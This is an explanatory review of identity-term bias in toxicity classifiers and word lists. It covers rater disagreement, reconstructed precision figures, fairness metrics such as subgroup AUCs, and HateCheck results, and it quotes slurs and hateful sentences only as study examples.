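Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, had a language model guess from each tweet and biography whether the tweet's author was affiliated with the LGBTQ community. They then trained a second model on those guesses and combined it with a classifier for reclaimed slurs. In development tests, the combined system scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a simpler system that read the same tweets and biographies. The differences were not statistically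 significant, so inferring identity brought no measurable benefit.

Better guesses might help, but people can lie about themselves. If a filter exempted everyone whose profile said "queer", abusive users would soon add the word. Guesses can also be wrong, and a wrong guess would expose somebody to the errors the system was supposed to prevent. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge concerns about privacy, consent and stereotyping, and say they used the guesses only for training and did not report results for individuals.

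A record of users' sexual orientation would also be dangerous in the wrong hands, and a platform might not use it to protect people. Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, cite leaked documents showing that TikTok's moderators deliberately suppressed posts featuring marginalized people, including disabled people. The strongest case for using identity is therefore limited to what writers choose to reveal in the post or the conversation, which a moderator can consider without building a profile of everyone who uses the site.

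### How labels change with the rater

Raters' judgments of what is toxic vary partly with their identities. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had three groups of American raters judge the same 25,500 news comments. One group identified as LGBTQ, one as African American and one, the control group, as neither. Five people from each group rated each comment's toxicity on a four-point scale.

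The African American raters' average toxicity score differed from the control group's by at least one point on 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ raters' average did on 12.5%. Profanity scores, which used a three-point scale, differed by that much on only 0.8% of comments. Raters largely agree on whether a comment contains swear words, which a list can detect fairly well, but they disagree much more about whether it is toxic, which is what a filter's operator usually wants to know.

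LGBTQ raters were slightly more likely than the control group to call a comment toxic, and African American raters showed no significant difference on that question. The groups disagreed more about individual comments, but in both directions, so the differences mostly cancelled out. Four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. All five LGBTQ raters, but no control raters, gave a toxic rating to a comment calling homosexuality a deviation from "normal human behavior". Goyal and colleagues chose these examples from the comments with the widest disagreement, so they do not show how often ratings diverge this much.

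Identity mentions appeared in 71% of the comments with large disagreements and in about 49% of the comments on which two groups' averages were identical. Goyal and colleagues had chosen two-thirds of all the comments because they mentioned one of the two minorities, so 71% is only slightly more than expected. The 49% is well below two-thirds, which makes it better evidence that identity mentions make agreement harder.

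A filter that allows the comment about gay family members is correct by the LGBTQ raters' labels and wrong by the control group's. Raters can also misjudge language they don't know, and Goyal and colleagues give African American English as an example.

Choosing raters from the group under discussion is reasonable, but members of one minority don't necessarily have expertise on another. Goyal and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each group's ratings and tested whether each one scored harmless comments with an identity term below toxic comments without one. The classifier trained on African American raters' labels did better than the control version for "Muslim" but worse for "gay" and "queer".

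## How little an identity-word match says about hostility

A word match helps a moderator only if posts containing the word are much more likely to be toxic than other posts. Zhou and colleagues publish enough figures to reconstruct that comparison for ToxTrig in one large set of tweets, though they don't report it themselves. In that set, slurs and swear words strongly predict a toxic label, but neutral identity terms barely predict one.

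### Working backwards from the published figures

Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) collected the English tweets over eleven days in 2017 for *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, and paid crowd workers to label each one abusive, hateful, spam or normal. Without the spam, Zhou and colleagues had about 32,000 toxic and 54,000 non-toxic tweets, so 37% were toxic. This was far higher than the share on Twitter itself, because Founta and colleagues had added tweets with a hostile tone and offensive vocabulary to have enough abuse to study.

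For each ToxTrig category, Zhou and colleagues report the correlation between a tweet's label and the presence of a word from that category. A correlation of 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. When both variables are yes-or-no, the correlation r has a simple form, in which w stands for a match:

r = [P(toxic and w) − P(toxic) × P(w)] / √[P(toxic) × (1 − P(toxic)) × P(w) × (1 − P(w))]

Rearranging it gives the share of matching tweets that are toxic:

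P(toxic | w) = P(toxic) + r × √[P(toxic) × (1 − P(toxic)) × (1 − P(w)) / P(w)]

The first term is the base rate, 37%, and the second is how far a match moves the estimate from that rate. For NOI terms, the neutral group names, r is 0.0445 and 4.43% of tweets match, so the second term is 0.0445 × 0.483 × 4.64, or about 0.10. This raises the estimate to 47%.

| Category | Tweets that match | Correlation with toxic label | Toxic share of matches | Likelihood ratio |
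|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NOI (neutral identity terms) | 4.4% | 0.0445 | 47% | 1.5 |
| OI (slurs and contested group terms) | 4.3% | 0.2641 | 98% | 75 |
| ONI (general swear words) | 25% | 0.6718 | 93% | 23 |

The last two columns are reconstructions, not published results. The likelihood ratio is the share of toxic tweets that contain a match divided by the share of non-toxic tweets that do. NOI terms appear in about 5.6% of toxic tweets and 3.7% of non-toxic ones, a ratio of 1.5. OI terms appear in about 11% and 0.15%, and swear words in about 63% and 2.7%.

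A slur in a tweet is stronger evidence of toxicity than a swear word, even though swear words have a much higher correlation with toxicity. Correlation also depends on how many of the toxic tweets contain a word from the category, and most contain no slur.

The error rates that Zhou and colleagues publish for trained classifiers on their test tweets also support the reconstruction. Those decimals are arithmetically possible only if 293 of the 602 matching tweets were non-toxic for NOI, 14 of 553 for OI and 205 of 3,236 for ONI. The toxic shares are then 51%, 97% and 94%. The gap between 47% and 51% for NOI is about as large as random sampling would plausibly produce. The ratio of 75 for OI, which is nearer 65 in the test counts, is the least certain number in the table because it rests on very few non-toxic tweets.

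### Why a rule based on neutral terms fails

About 3,800 of the 86,000 tweets contain an NOI term, of which roughly 1,800 are toxic and 2,000 are not. A filter that flags all of them makes about 2,000 errors, one that flags none makes about 1,800, and one that flags half at random makes about 1,900. A program that uses only the presence of an NOI match can't improve on these rules, so nearly half its decisions on those tweets will be wrong.

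Zhou and colleagues ran an experiment similar to this one as a step towards reducing bias in a larger model. They trained simple classifiers on one category of trigger words at a time. The NOI classifier labelled about 63% of tweets correctly. Always answering "non-toxic" would do equally well, since 54,000 of the 86,000 tweets are non-toxic. The OI classifier reached 67%, in line with the 66.9% that the reconstruction predicts for calling every OI match toxic and everything else non-toxic.

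Zhou and colleagues attribute both low scores to the rarity of the words, and rarity explains most of the shortfall. Even a person who judged every NOI tweet perfectly but labelled all the others harmless would be right only 65% of the time. The equivalent ceiling for OI is 67%. The OI classifier therefore nearly reached its ceiling, while the NOI classifier gained nothing measurable from its words. Swear words are common enough to make a difference, and by the same arithmetic a rule that flagged every ONI match would be right about 85% of the time.

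Some of the 1,800 toxic tweets with an NOI term also contain a slur or a swear word, which may be why they were labeled toxic. Among all tweets without a swear word, the reconstructed toxic share is about 18%. Tweets with an NOI term but no slur or swear word are therefore probably labeled toxic much less often than 47% of the time, though the published figures don't show how much less.

### When toxic posts are rare

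In most places where a filter would run, far fewer than 37% of posts are toxic. Founta and colleagues put the frequency of abusive tweets at between 0.1% and 3%, depending on the kind of abuse. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label random tweets from one day in September 2022. Hate speech made up 0.7% on average across eight languages and four countries, and 0.4% in English. Offensive but not hateful posts were several times more common. So 2% is a reasonable illustrative rate for toxic posts of all kinds.

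In a hypothetical set of 10,000 posts, 200 are toxic, and the trigger words are as common within each class as they are in the Founta tweets.

| Category | Toxic posts that match | Harmless posts that match | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NOI | 11 | 365 | 3% |
| OI | 22 | 15 | 60% |
| ONI | 126 | 262 | 32% |

An NOI match raises the chance that a post is toxic from 2% to 3%. A moderator who reviewed all 376 matches would find 11 toxic posts and miss the other 189. In the research data, 93% of swear-word matches are toxic, but at a 2% base rate only about one in three would be. Slur matches would be the most reliable, but two in five would still be harmless.

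A direct count for an ordinary list gives a similar result. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, looked for 1,532 slurs from Hatebase and 298 swear words from another site in a version of the Founta data that includes spam. They found a listed word in 31,945 tweets, 83% of which were labeled toxic. The list matched 82% of the toxic tweets and 8% of the rest. At those rates, if only 2% of tweets were toxic, about 17% of the tweets it matched would be toxic.

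Their counts also separate hate speech from other abuse. Only 8% of the tweets with a listed word were labelled "hateful", compared with 5% of all tweets. And 46% of the hateful tweets contained no listed word, compared with 13% of the abusive ones. So even the high toxic shares for slurs and swear words mostly reflect crude language. A match on this combined list is weak evidence of hostility towards a group, nearly as weak as an NOI match is for toxicity.

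All of these projections assume that word rates within each class are the same on the site in question as in the research data, which is the weakest part of the calculation. On a forum for gay teenagers, a match for "gay" could even be evidence that a post is harmless. The targets of hatred also vary by place. Religious hatred, mostly against Muslims, made up 41% of the hate speech in Tonneau and colleagues' Indian sample and none of it in their Kenyan one, so "Muslim" can't have the same likelihood ratio in both countries. The way Founta and colleagues chose their extra tweets probably also makes listed words look more typical of abuse than they are.

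Tonneau and colleagues' results for trained models suggest that such figures can differ greatly between datasets. Average precision, which summarizes precision across all the thresholds at which a model could flag posts, averaged 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. The rarity of hate speech accounts for some of the drop, but they also found that models confused offensive posts with hateful ones, and that the academic datasets underrepresented some common targets, particularly political groups.

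### What the labels record

The 98% for slurs and 93% for swear words measure agreement with the labels of crowd workers who saw only the text of each tweet, without profiles or earlier messages to show whether two people were fighting or joking. Nearly half of the workers who labeled Founta and colleagues' original 80,000 tweets were Venezuelan and about a tenth were American, so many may not have recognized American slang or a reclaimed slur.

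The labeling instructions also favored marking swearing as toxic. They defined abusive language as "strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language using profanity", whether it expressed contempt or merely intense emotion. A tweet that swears with delight arguably fits this definition, so part of the link between swear words and the toxic label comes from the definition itself.

Raters may also take shortcuts. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) describes how some may score a comment as toxic when they spot a curse word, even if a closer reading would change their minds, and may pass an abusive comment that contains no such word. Others may sincerely regard the word itself as toxic. Both shortcuts make a word list look more accurate than it is, because the raters' scores then depend on the same words as the list.

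Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, measured how seeing the conversation changes raters' labels. They took 8,018 of the Founta tweets that had at least one earlier message in the thread. Crowd workers labeled them once with the earlier messages and, about three months later, once without. Workers labeled 18% of the tweets abusive when they saw each tweet alone and 10% when they could see the conversation. One user writes "I'm fucking hanging up now", which sounds like the end of a quarrel, but the previous message shows that it is a joke about a phone call somebody else was planning to make.

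The correlation between profanity and the abusive label fell from 0.77 to 0.39 when raters saw context. Menini and colleagues don't say how many of the tweets contained profanity. If 15% to 25% did, the formula above implies that raters who saw no context labeled 70% to 89% of the profane tweets abusive, while raters who saw context labeled only 30% to 38% of them abusive. A swear-word list would then be less than half as precise when measured against the labels made with context.

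By 2019 abusive tweets had disappeared from Twitter more often than harmless ones, so the sample probably leaves out some of the worst. Context can also make a message seem more toxic, as it did in a study of 250 Wikipedia comments that Menini and colleagues cite. But raters in that study saw only the parent comment and the discussion's title, and Menini and colleagues found that raters called fewer tweets abusive when there were more earlier tweets.

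They didn't report results for slurs separately. The estimate for OI terms is still fragile because it depends on the very few slur tweets labeled non-toxic. If raters who knew the speaker and the conversation had relabeled one in five of the toxic slur tweets as non-toxic, the likelihood ratio would fall from 75 to about 6, and precision at a 2% base rate would fall from 60% to 11%. A change of that size is plausible given Dorn and colleagues' results for slurs used within the group, although they deliberately picked tweets that seemed harmless.

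### Differences between identity terms

The 47% for NOI terms is an average over 26 search patterns, and the figure may differ between terms such as "female" and "gay". The best evidence on individual groups comes from Civil Comments, a collection of 1.8 million comments from online discussions. Human raters marked the identities mentioned in part of the data. Overall, 8% of the comments are toxic. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) and *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias* (Vaidya, Mai and Ning, 2019) both break this figure down by identity.

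| Identity mentioned | Toxic share, Borkan and colleagues | Toxic share, Vaidya and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Christian | – | 5.6% |
| Female | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| Male | 15.0% | 9.6% |
| Muslim | – | 14.9% |
| White | – | 17.8% |
| Homosexual | 28.4% | 19.0% |
| Black | – | 19.7% |
| Transgender | 21.3% | – |
| Heterosexual | 22.8% | – |

Where the two papers cover the same group, the second gives a figure about a third lower, and neither explains why, so comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons across columns. Within a column, a mention of Christians makes a toxic label less likely than the 8% average, while a mention of gay people makes it at least twice as likely. A single figure for "identity terms" hides that difference. The high rates for "white" and "heterosexual" suggest that an identity mention is partly a sign of a heated topic, whichever group it names.

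A developer might respond by giving each term its own weight. The weights would need data from wherever the list will be used, because the ranking of groups by share of toxic posts varies between datasets. *ModelCitizens* (2025) contains 6,822 posts about eight groups, drawn from a collection of machine-generated statements. In that dataset, 45% of the posts about Muslims are toxic, compared with 34% of those about LGBTQ+ people, whereas in Civil Comments the share is higher for LGBTQ+ people.

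Even with a well-chosen weight, a match alone wouldn't justify removing a post. On the higher of the two estimates, 28% of the comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, so a filter that removed them all would be wrong about seven times in ten. That estimate implies a likelihood ratio of about 4.6, three times the average for NOI terms. With the same ratio on a site where 2% of posts are toxic, less than 9% of the posts removed would be toxic.

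## How trained classifiers learn the same associations and how this is measured

A trained classifier learns from examples instead of using a built-in word list. Its developers give a training program thousands of posts that people have labeled toxic or harmless, and the program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its scores match those labels as closely as possible. Because the classifier processes the whole post, it could in principle distinguish "Muslims have no place in this town" from the complaint about a missing mosque, which no list of single words can do. Yet early classifiers from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, gave high toxicity scores to "I am a gay man". Between 2017 and 2021, researchers explained much of the reason and developed several ways to measure the problem.

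### How an identity word comes to predict the label

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the fault to Jigsaw's training data, 127,820 comments from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. Bayes' rule turns these figures into the share of comments with "gay" that were toxic:

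P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

The last column of the table shows the same calculation for other words. The published frequencies are rounded, so the results for rare words are rough.

| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Implied toxic share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
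| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| Muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

By these figures, "gay" was about 13 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones. The equivalent ratio for NOI terms in the Founta tweets, averaged over many words, was only 1.5.

Training therefore reduces the total error by raising the score of any comment that contains "gay". This is a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a surface feature and a label that does not reflect what makes a text toxic. Dixon and colleagues' classifier was a convolutional neural network, an older design that can take neighboring words into account, but it had few harmless uses of "gay" to learn from. By the estimate above, only about 270 of the roughly 640 comments containing the word were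 harmless. In a sentence as short as "I am a gay man", the other words are so common that they provide almost no information, so the score depends mostly on "gay". Short comments were also more often toxic in this collection, which made the problem worse.

Wikipedia's commenters produced that imbalance themselves, but researchers can also create one by using a word list to search for posts. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase and found 33,458 users who had posted them. They downloaded 85.4 million tweets from those users' timelines and drew a random sample of about 25,000 that contained a Hatebase term. At least three crowd workers labeled each tweet. By majority vote, 5% of the tweets were hate speech, 76% were offensive but not hateful, and about 17% were neither.

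Zhou and colleagues calculate that 83% of the collection is toxic if hateful and offensive tweets both count. If a word unrelated to abuse were spread evenly through the collection, 83% of the tweets containing it would be toxic. The harmless tweets are also unusual, because each had to contain a Hatebase term to be included. Some matched by accident, through words such as "bird" and "charlie". An ordinary tweet about a Muslim neighbor or a lesbian wedding was excluded unless it also contained a listed word, so a classifier trained on the collection has few harmless mentions of these groups to learn from.

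Davidson and colleagues found that their own classifier, a simple statistical model that used words and short phrases, made both of the errors expected of a word list. It misclassified a tweet that included "As a gay man it's awesome to see an openly queer actor". It also failed to flag a tweet that contained no slur but said that people who aren't Anglo-Saxon Protestants have no right to be alive in the United States.

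Labels can add to the problem when raters respond to single words. Davidson and colleagues told their workers that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech, and asked them to consider how the word was used. The workers still labeled as hate speech a tweet that called for a boycott of the "racist" team name Redskins. Davidson and colleagues suspect the workers skimmed it. The Founta raters also worked without seeing the surrounding conversation, and Menini and colleagues found that raters are more likely to choose an abusive label when they lack that context. A classifier that accurately reproduces such labels will also reproduce the raters' shortcuts.

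Some later classifiers learned these associations from an earlier classifier, Perspective. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers used Perspective's scores as training labels and then evaluated the resulting systems against Perspective. If Perspective scores a harmless sentence too high, a system trained this way learns to do the same, and the evaluation counts the copied mistake as correct.

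### False positive rates for each term

The most direct measurement is the share of harmless texts containing a given term t that the classifier flags, which is the false positive rate for that term, or FPR(t). Zhou and colleagues calculated it for RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they trained on the Founta tweets. It flagged 10% of the harmless tweets with a plain identity term (NOI), 65% of those with a swear word and 86% of those with a slur (OI). Its accuracy and F1 scores imply a rate of roughly 5% for all harmless tweets. So the classifier treated slurs and swear words much as a word list would, but it flagged harmless tweets with plain identity terms at only about twice its average rate. The figure for slurs is the least reliable because it is based on only 14 harmless tweets.

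The same kind of classifier did worse on Davidson and colleagues' tweets, flagging 25% of the harmless tweets that contained an NOI term. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 28 such tweets, so the difference may be partly due to chance, but it is in the direction we would expect from keyword sampling.

Dixon and colleagues condensed the rates for many terms into one number, the false positive equality difference:

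Equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR(t)|, summed over all terms t

Suppose the overall false positive rate is 20% and three terms have rates of 40%, 10% and 10%. The differences are 20, 10 and 10 percentage points, which add up to 40. A system that treats every term alike scores 0, but so does one that never flags anything, so a low sum doesn't prove that a system works. The sum also doesn't show which terms have the problem, and an unusually low rate adds to it just as a high one does. Dixon and colleagues calculate a matching sum for false negatives because their standard of fairness, equality of odds, requires both error rates to be the same for every term.

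Error rates also require a threshold, the score above which a comment counts as flagged, and a website may choose a different threshold from the researchers'. The harm also depends on what the site does with flagged comments. If it deletes them all, people who write "gay" lose harmless comments. Dixon and colleagues also imagine a site where moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores. Harmless comments containing "gay" would then appear sooner, delaying other comments.

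Equal error rates don't make flags equally reliable either. In the Civil Comments data, 28% of the comments about homosexuality are toxic on the higher estimate, compared with 8% of all comments. If a classifier caught 80% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones in both groups, 76% of its flags on comments about homosexuality would be correct, compared with 41% of its flags overall. Equalizing this precision would require unequal error rates. Garg and colleagues list five definitions of fairness that researchers apply to toxicity classifiers and point out that no system can satisfy them all.

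### Changing only the identity word

Real comments about gay people differ from other comments in more than the word "gay", so a high false positive rate on them could have several causes. To isolate the effect of the identity term, Dixon and colleagues wrote template sentences and put different terms in the same slot. The harmless templates include "I am a [term] person, ask me anything", and the toxic ones include "I hate all [term]". The templates and about 50 terms produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic.

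The simplest use of a template is to compare two scores. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give the example of classifiers that label "Some people are gay" toxic but "Some people are straight" harmless. Since the sentences are otherwise identical, the identity word must account for the difference. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) applies the method to people's names, because the name of someone often mentioned in hostile posts can acquire the same kind of association.

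A swap test can miss a fault that affects both words equally. If a classifier flags a harmless sentence in both its gay and straight versions, the test finds no gap even though both decisions are wrong. Some swaps also change what a sentence means, so the scores may differ for good reason. "The law stopped gay couples from marrying" was true in many countries, but the same sentence about straight couples describes a law that hardly any country has had. Template sentences are also short and simple, so while they can expose a strong reaction to one word, they reveal little about how a classifier handles an argument several paragraphs long.

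### Comparing the order of scores

Borkan and colleagues, who also worked at Jigsaw, wanted measures that did not depend on a threshold and that worked on real comments. They started from the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the share of all possible pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment in which the toxic comment has the higher score, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ordering, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

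An overall AUC can be high even when a classifier ranks comments about one group poorly. Borkan and colleagues therefore divide comments into a subgroup, which mentions a particular identity, and a background, which doesn't. They calculate three AUCs from different parts of the data. In the names of these AUCs, "positive" means toxic and "negative" means harmless.

| Measure | Harmless comments | Toxic comments | What a low value indicates |
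|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | The classifier can't separate harmless from toxic comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Subgroup | Background | Harmless comments about the group score too high, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Background | Subgroup | Toxic comments about the group score too low, so false negatives are likely |

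An invented example with eight comments shows how the three can differ.

| | Scores of harmless comments | Scores of toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Comments with "gay" | 0.55, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.95 |
| Other comments | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.80 |

Within the "gay" comments, both toxic scores exceed both harmless ones, so all four pairs are in order and the subgroup AUC is 1. The BNSP AUC compares the toxic "gay" comments, at 0.90 and 0.95, with the harmless comments from elsewhere, at 0.10 and 0.30, and is also 1. The BPSN AUC compares the harmless "gay" comments with the toxic comments from elsewhere. Three of those four pairs are in order, but the harmless comment at 0.70 scores higher than the toxic one at 0.60, so the AUC is 0.75. The overall AUC is 15/16, or 0.94, which would not raise concern.

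With a threshold of 0.50, the classifier flags both harmless comments containing "gay" and neither of the other two harmless comments, so the false positive rates are 100% and 0%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 brings both rates to 0%, but the classifier then misses the toxic comment that scored 0.60. No single threshold sorts all eight comments correctly, although a separate threshold for each row would.

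On these measures, a word list that includes "gay" does far worse than the invented classifier. The list flags every comment containing "gay", so toxic and harmless comments in the subgroup always tie, and the subgroup AUC is exactly 0.5. The BPSN AUC can't exceed 0.5, because toxic comments outside the subgroup can at best tie with the harmless ones in it.

Borkan and colleagues compared two versions of Perspective's toxicity classifier, the original and the sixth, in which Jigsaw had tried to reduce the bias. On template sentences, the original had low BPSN AUCs for "homosexual", "gay" and "lesbian" but high subgroup AUCs for every term. As in the invented example, it could tell attacks on gay people from harmless sentences about them, but it scored both too high.

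For real comments of under 100 characters that mentioned gay people, the original version's scores for harmless and toxic comments overlapped almost completely. The classifier could barely tell them apart, and no change of threshold would fix that. Tests with the templates had ranked the groups in much the same order but understated the problem.

The three AUCs can also miss shifts in a group's scores. If every harmless comment about bisexual people scores 0.4 and every other harmless comment scores 0.1, all three values can still be 1, as long as every toxic comment scores higher. Borkan and colleagues found upward shifts like this for "bisexual", "trans", "queer" and "black", and added the average equality gap to detect them. For harmless comments, this gap is the probability that a comment about the group scores higher than one from the background, minus 0.5. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5,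 with 0 as the ideal, and the invented "gay" comments above have the worst possible value, 0.5. None of the measures detects a wider spread in a group's scores if it doesn't cause any misordering.

The AUCs also don't depend on how common toxic comments are, so groups can be compared even if one attracts far more abuse. This corrects a weakness in the pinned AUC, an earlier measure by Dixon and colleagues that changed with the balance of toxic and harmless comments in each group. But a good AUC doesn't show how precise a classifier will be on a site where toxic comments are rare.

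The subgroups depend on human raters, who recorded which identities each of 450,000 comments mentioned. Raters pick up phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a list of identity terms might miss, but they also overlook some mentions. Reyero Lobo and colleagues searched about 19,000 of the comments that raters had not connected with gender or sexual orientation and found relevant terms in 575, or 3%. Some matches were mistaken, as with "unfit to serve". The comments with real matches were counted in the background group, which is meant to contain no mentions of the identity, and this makes the comparison slightly less accurate.

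### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) helps show which kinds of sentence cause a classifier's errors, which an average over real comments doesn't. It uses functional tests, a method from software engineering that checks one behavior at a time with cases whose correct answer is known. The researchers collected 59 candidate behaviors from earlier research and from interviews with 21 people at 16 British, German and American organizations that deal with online hate. They kept 29, leaving out those involving humor, for example, where people disagree about what is hateful, and any that require context beyond a single text.

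Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences and eleven contain harmless ones. Each harmless sentence closely resembles a hateful one, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants". Most of the sentences come from templates that cover seven groups equally: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

Röttger and colleagues wrote 3,901 test cases for HateCheck and had five trained annotators judge each one. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of cases. The researchers discarded the rest, along with every other case from the same templates, which left 3,728. Annotators of real posts agree much less often. Because agreement on the HateCheck cases was so high, a classifier's failures on them can't be attributed to doubt about the right answer.

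In December 2020 and January 2021, the team tested four systems. Two were versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, one trained on the Davidson tweets and the other on the Founta tweets. The other two were the commercial services Perspective and SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of cases each system classified correctly.

| Type of case | Cases | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
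|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral identity mentions | 126 | 21 | 59 | 84 | 100 |
| Positive identity mentions | 189 | 22 | 53 | 54 | 100 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 81 | 40 | 33 | 28 | 19 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 173 | 27 | 33 | 16 | 80 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 141 | 29 | 30 | 18 | 79 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 133 | 13 | 12 | 4 | 96 |
| All hateful cases | 2,563 | 76 | 66 | 90 | 9 |

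SiftNinja's perfect scores on identity mentions mean little, because it missed 91% of the hateful cases. A program that flagged nothing would have done even better on the harmless cases. Perspective was the best of the four overall and handled sentences such as "I live with two Muslims" fairly well, but it flagged nearly half of the sentences that praised a group. The Perspective figures are based on its score for attacks on identity, with a cutoff of 50%, so they aren't directly comparable with results for its general toxicity score.

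The BERT model trained on the Davidson tweets flagged four out of five neutral mentions of groups, nearly as many as a list of group names would flag. Röttger and colleagues had given extra weight to the few hateful tweets in its training data, which probably increased its false positives.

The results for reclaimed slurs are more revealing when broken down by word. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

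| Reclaimed word | Cases | BERT (Davidson) correct | BERT (Founta) correct | Perspective correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| b\*tch | 15 | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| queer | 15 | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| n\*gga | 19 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| f\*ggot and its short form | 32 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Each classifier accepts friendly in-group uses of only one or two words and almost always flags others, and the two BERT models accept different words. This suggests that the classifiers have not learned to recognize friendly in-group use in general. The labels in the training data probably explain this pattern. Davidson and colleagues' raters often judged tweets with "n\*gga" or "b\*tch" to be offensive rather than hateful, and Röttger and colleagues counted offensive tweets as non-hateful. The model trained on those tweets accepts both words.

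The same labels may also explain why the BERT model trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets classified only 35% of the template cases about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other six groups. Davidson and colleagues noticed that their raters treated racist and homophobic language as hateful but sexist language as merely offensive.

Counter-speech is hard to classify because it repeats the wording of the attack. Training labels can make this worse if raters count quotations as offenses. *Detecting Unintended Social Bias in Toxic Language Datasets* (Sahoo, Gupta and Bhattacharyya, 2022) labels comments that quote someone else's prejudiced statement as biased, on the grounds that a quotation does as much harm as the original. Its labels cover social bias rather than hate speech, but a classifier trained on such labels would learn to flag many sentences that HateCheck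 treats as harmless.

Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a HateCheck test shows only that a system lacks one particular weakness. The test cases are in English, average nine words, and include no surrounding conversation. About two-thirds of them are hateful, so overall accuracy on HateCheck doesn't predict accuracy on a real site. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but drops the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words spelled like slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

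### Two early repairs

If too few harmless examples cause the problem, adding more should reduce it. Dixon and colleagues took 4,620 passages containing overrepresented identity terms from Wikipedia articles. They assumed these passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 confirmed this for 99.5%. For each term, they added enough passages to lower the toxic share of examples containing it to the average for comments of similar length. They also trained a control classifier with 4,620 random passages added, to check whether extra data of any kind would help.

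| Measure | Original | Random passages added | Identity passages added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Equality difference, false positives | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| Equality difference, false negatives | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |

The repair cut the false positive equality difference by 29% with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. This measure adds up the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate, so with about 50 terms it can't exceed about 50 for one classifier. The published sums are higher than that, so they probably cover all ten training runs of each version. If so, the average gap fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10, which leaves two-thirds of it in place.

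Borkan and colleagues' tests of Perspective show how well the method worked in a live service. For the sixth version, Jigsaw had added harmless examples, most of them short comments. On real short comments, that version did better than the original for most identities, but it did little better when comments of all lengths were included. Even on short comments, results did not improve for groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless examples, such as Black and Asian people. Developers must therefore know in advance which words need added examples, and examples in one style of writing may not help with another.

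Kennedy and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, left the data alone and changed what the training program tries to minimize. They first estimated how much each group name contributes to a post's score. To do this, they removed the name and measured how far the score moved, repeating the comparison with different neighboring words so that the result did not depend on one particular phrase. They then added a penalty to the usual training error:

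New error = usual error + α × Σ φ(w)²

Here φ(w) is the contribution of group name w, the sum runs over the group names in the post, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring penalizes one large contribution more than several small ones with the same total. The program can still use a group name, but the penalty pushes it to rely on the rest of the sentence as much as possible.

Kennedy and colleagues tried this on BERT with posts from Gab and Stormfront, two sites with much hate speech. Compared with ordinary training, the penalty reduced false positives on New York Times articles that mention the groups, and accuracy on Gab and Stormfront posts stayed the same or improved. Deleting the groups' names from the posts also reduced false positives, but it removes information the classifier needs to recognize an attack on a group.

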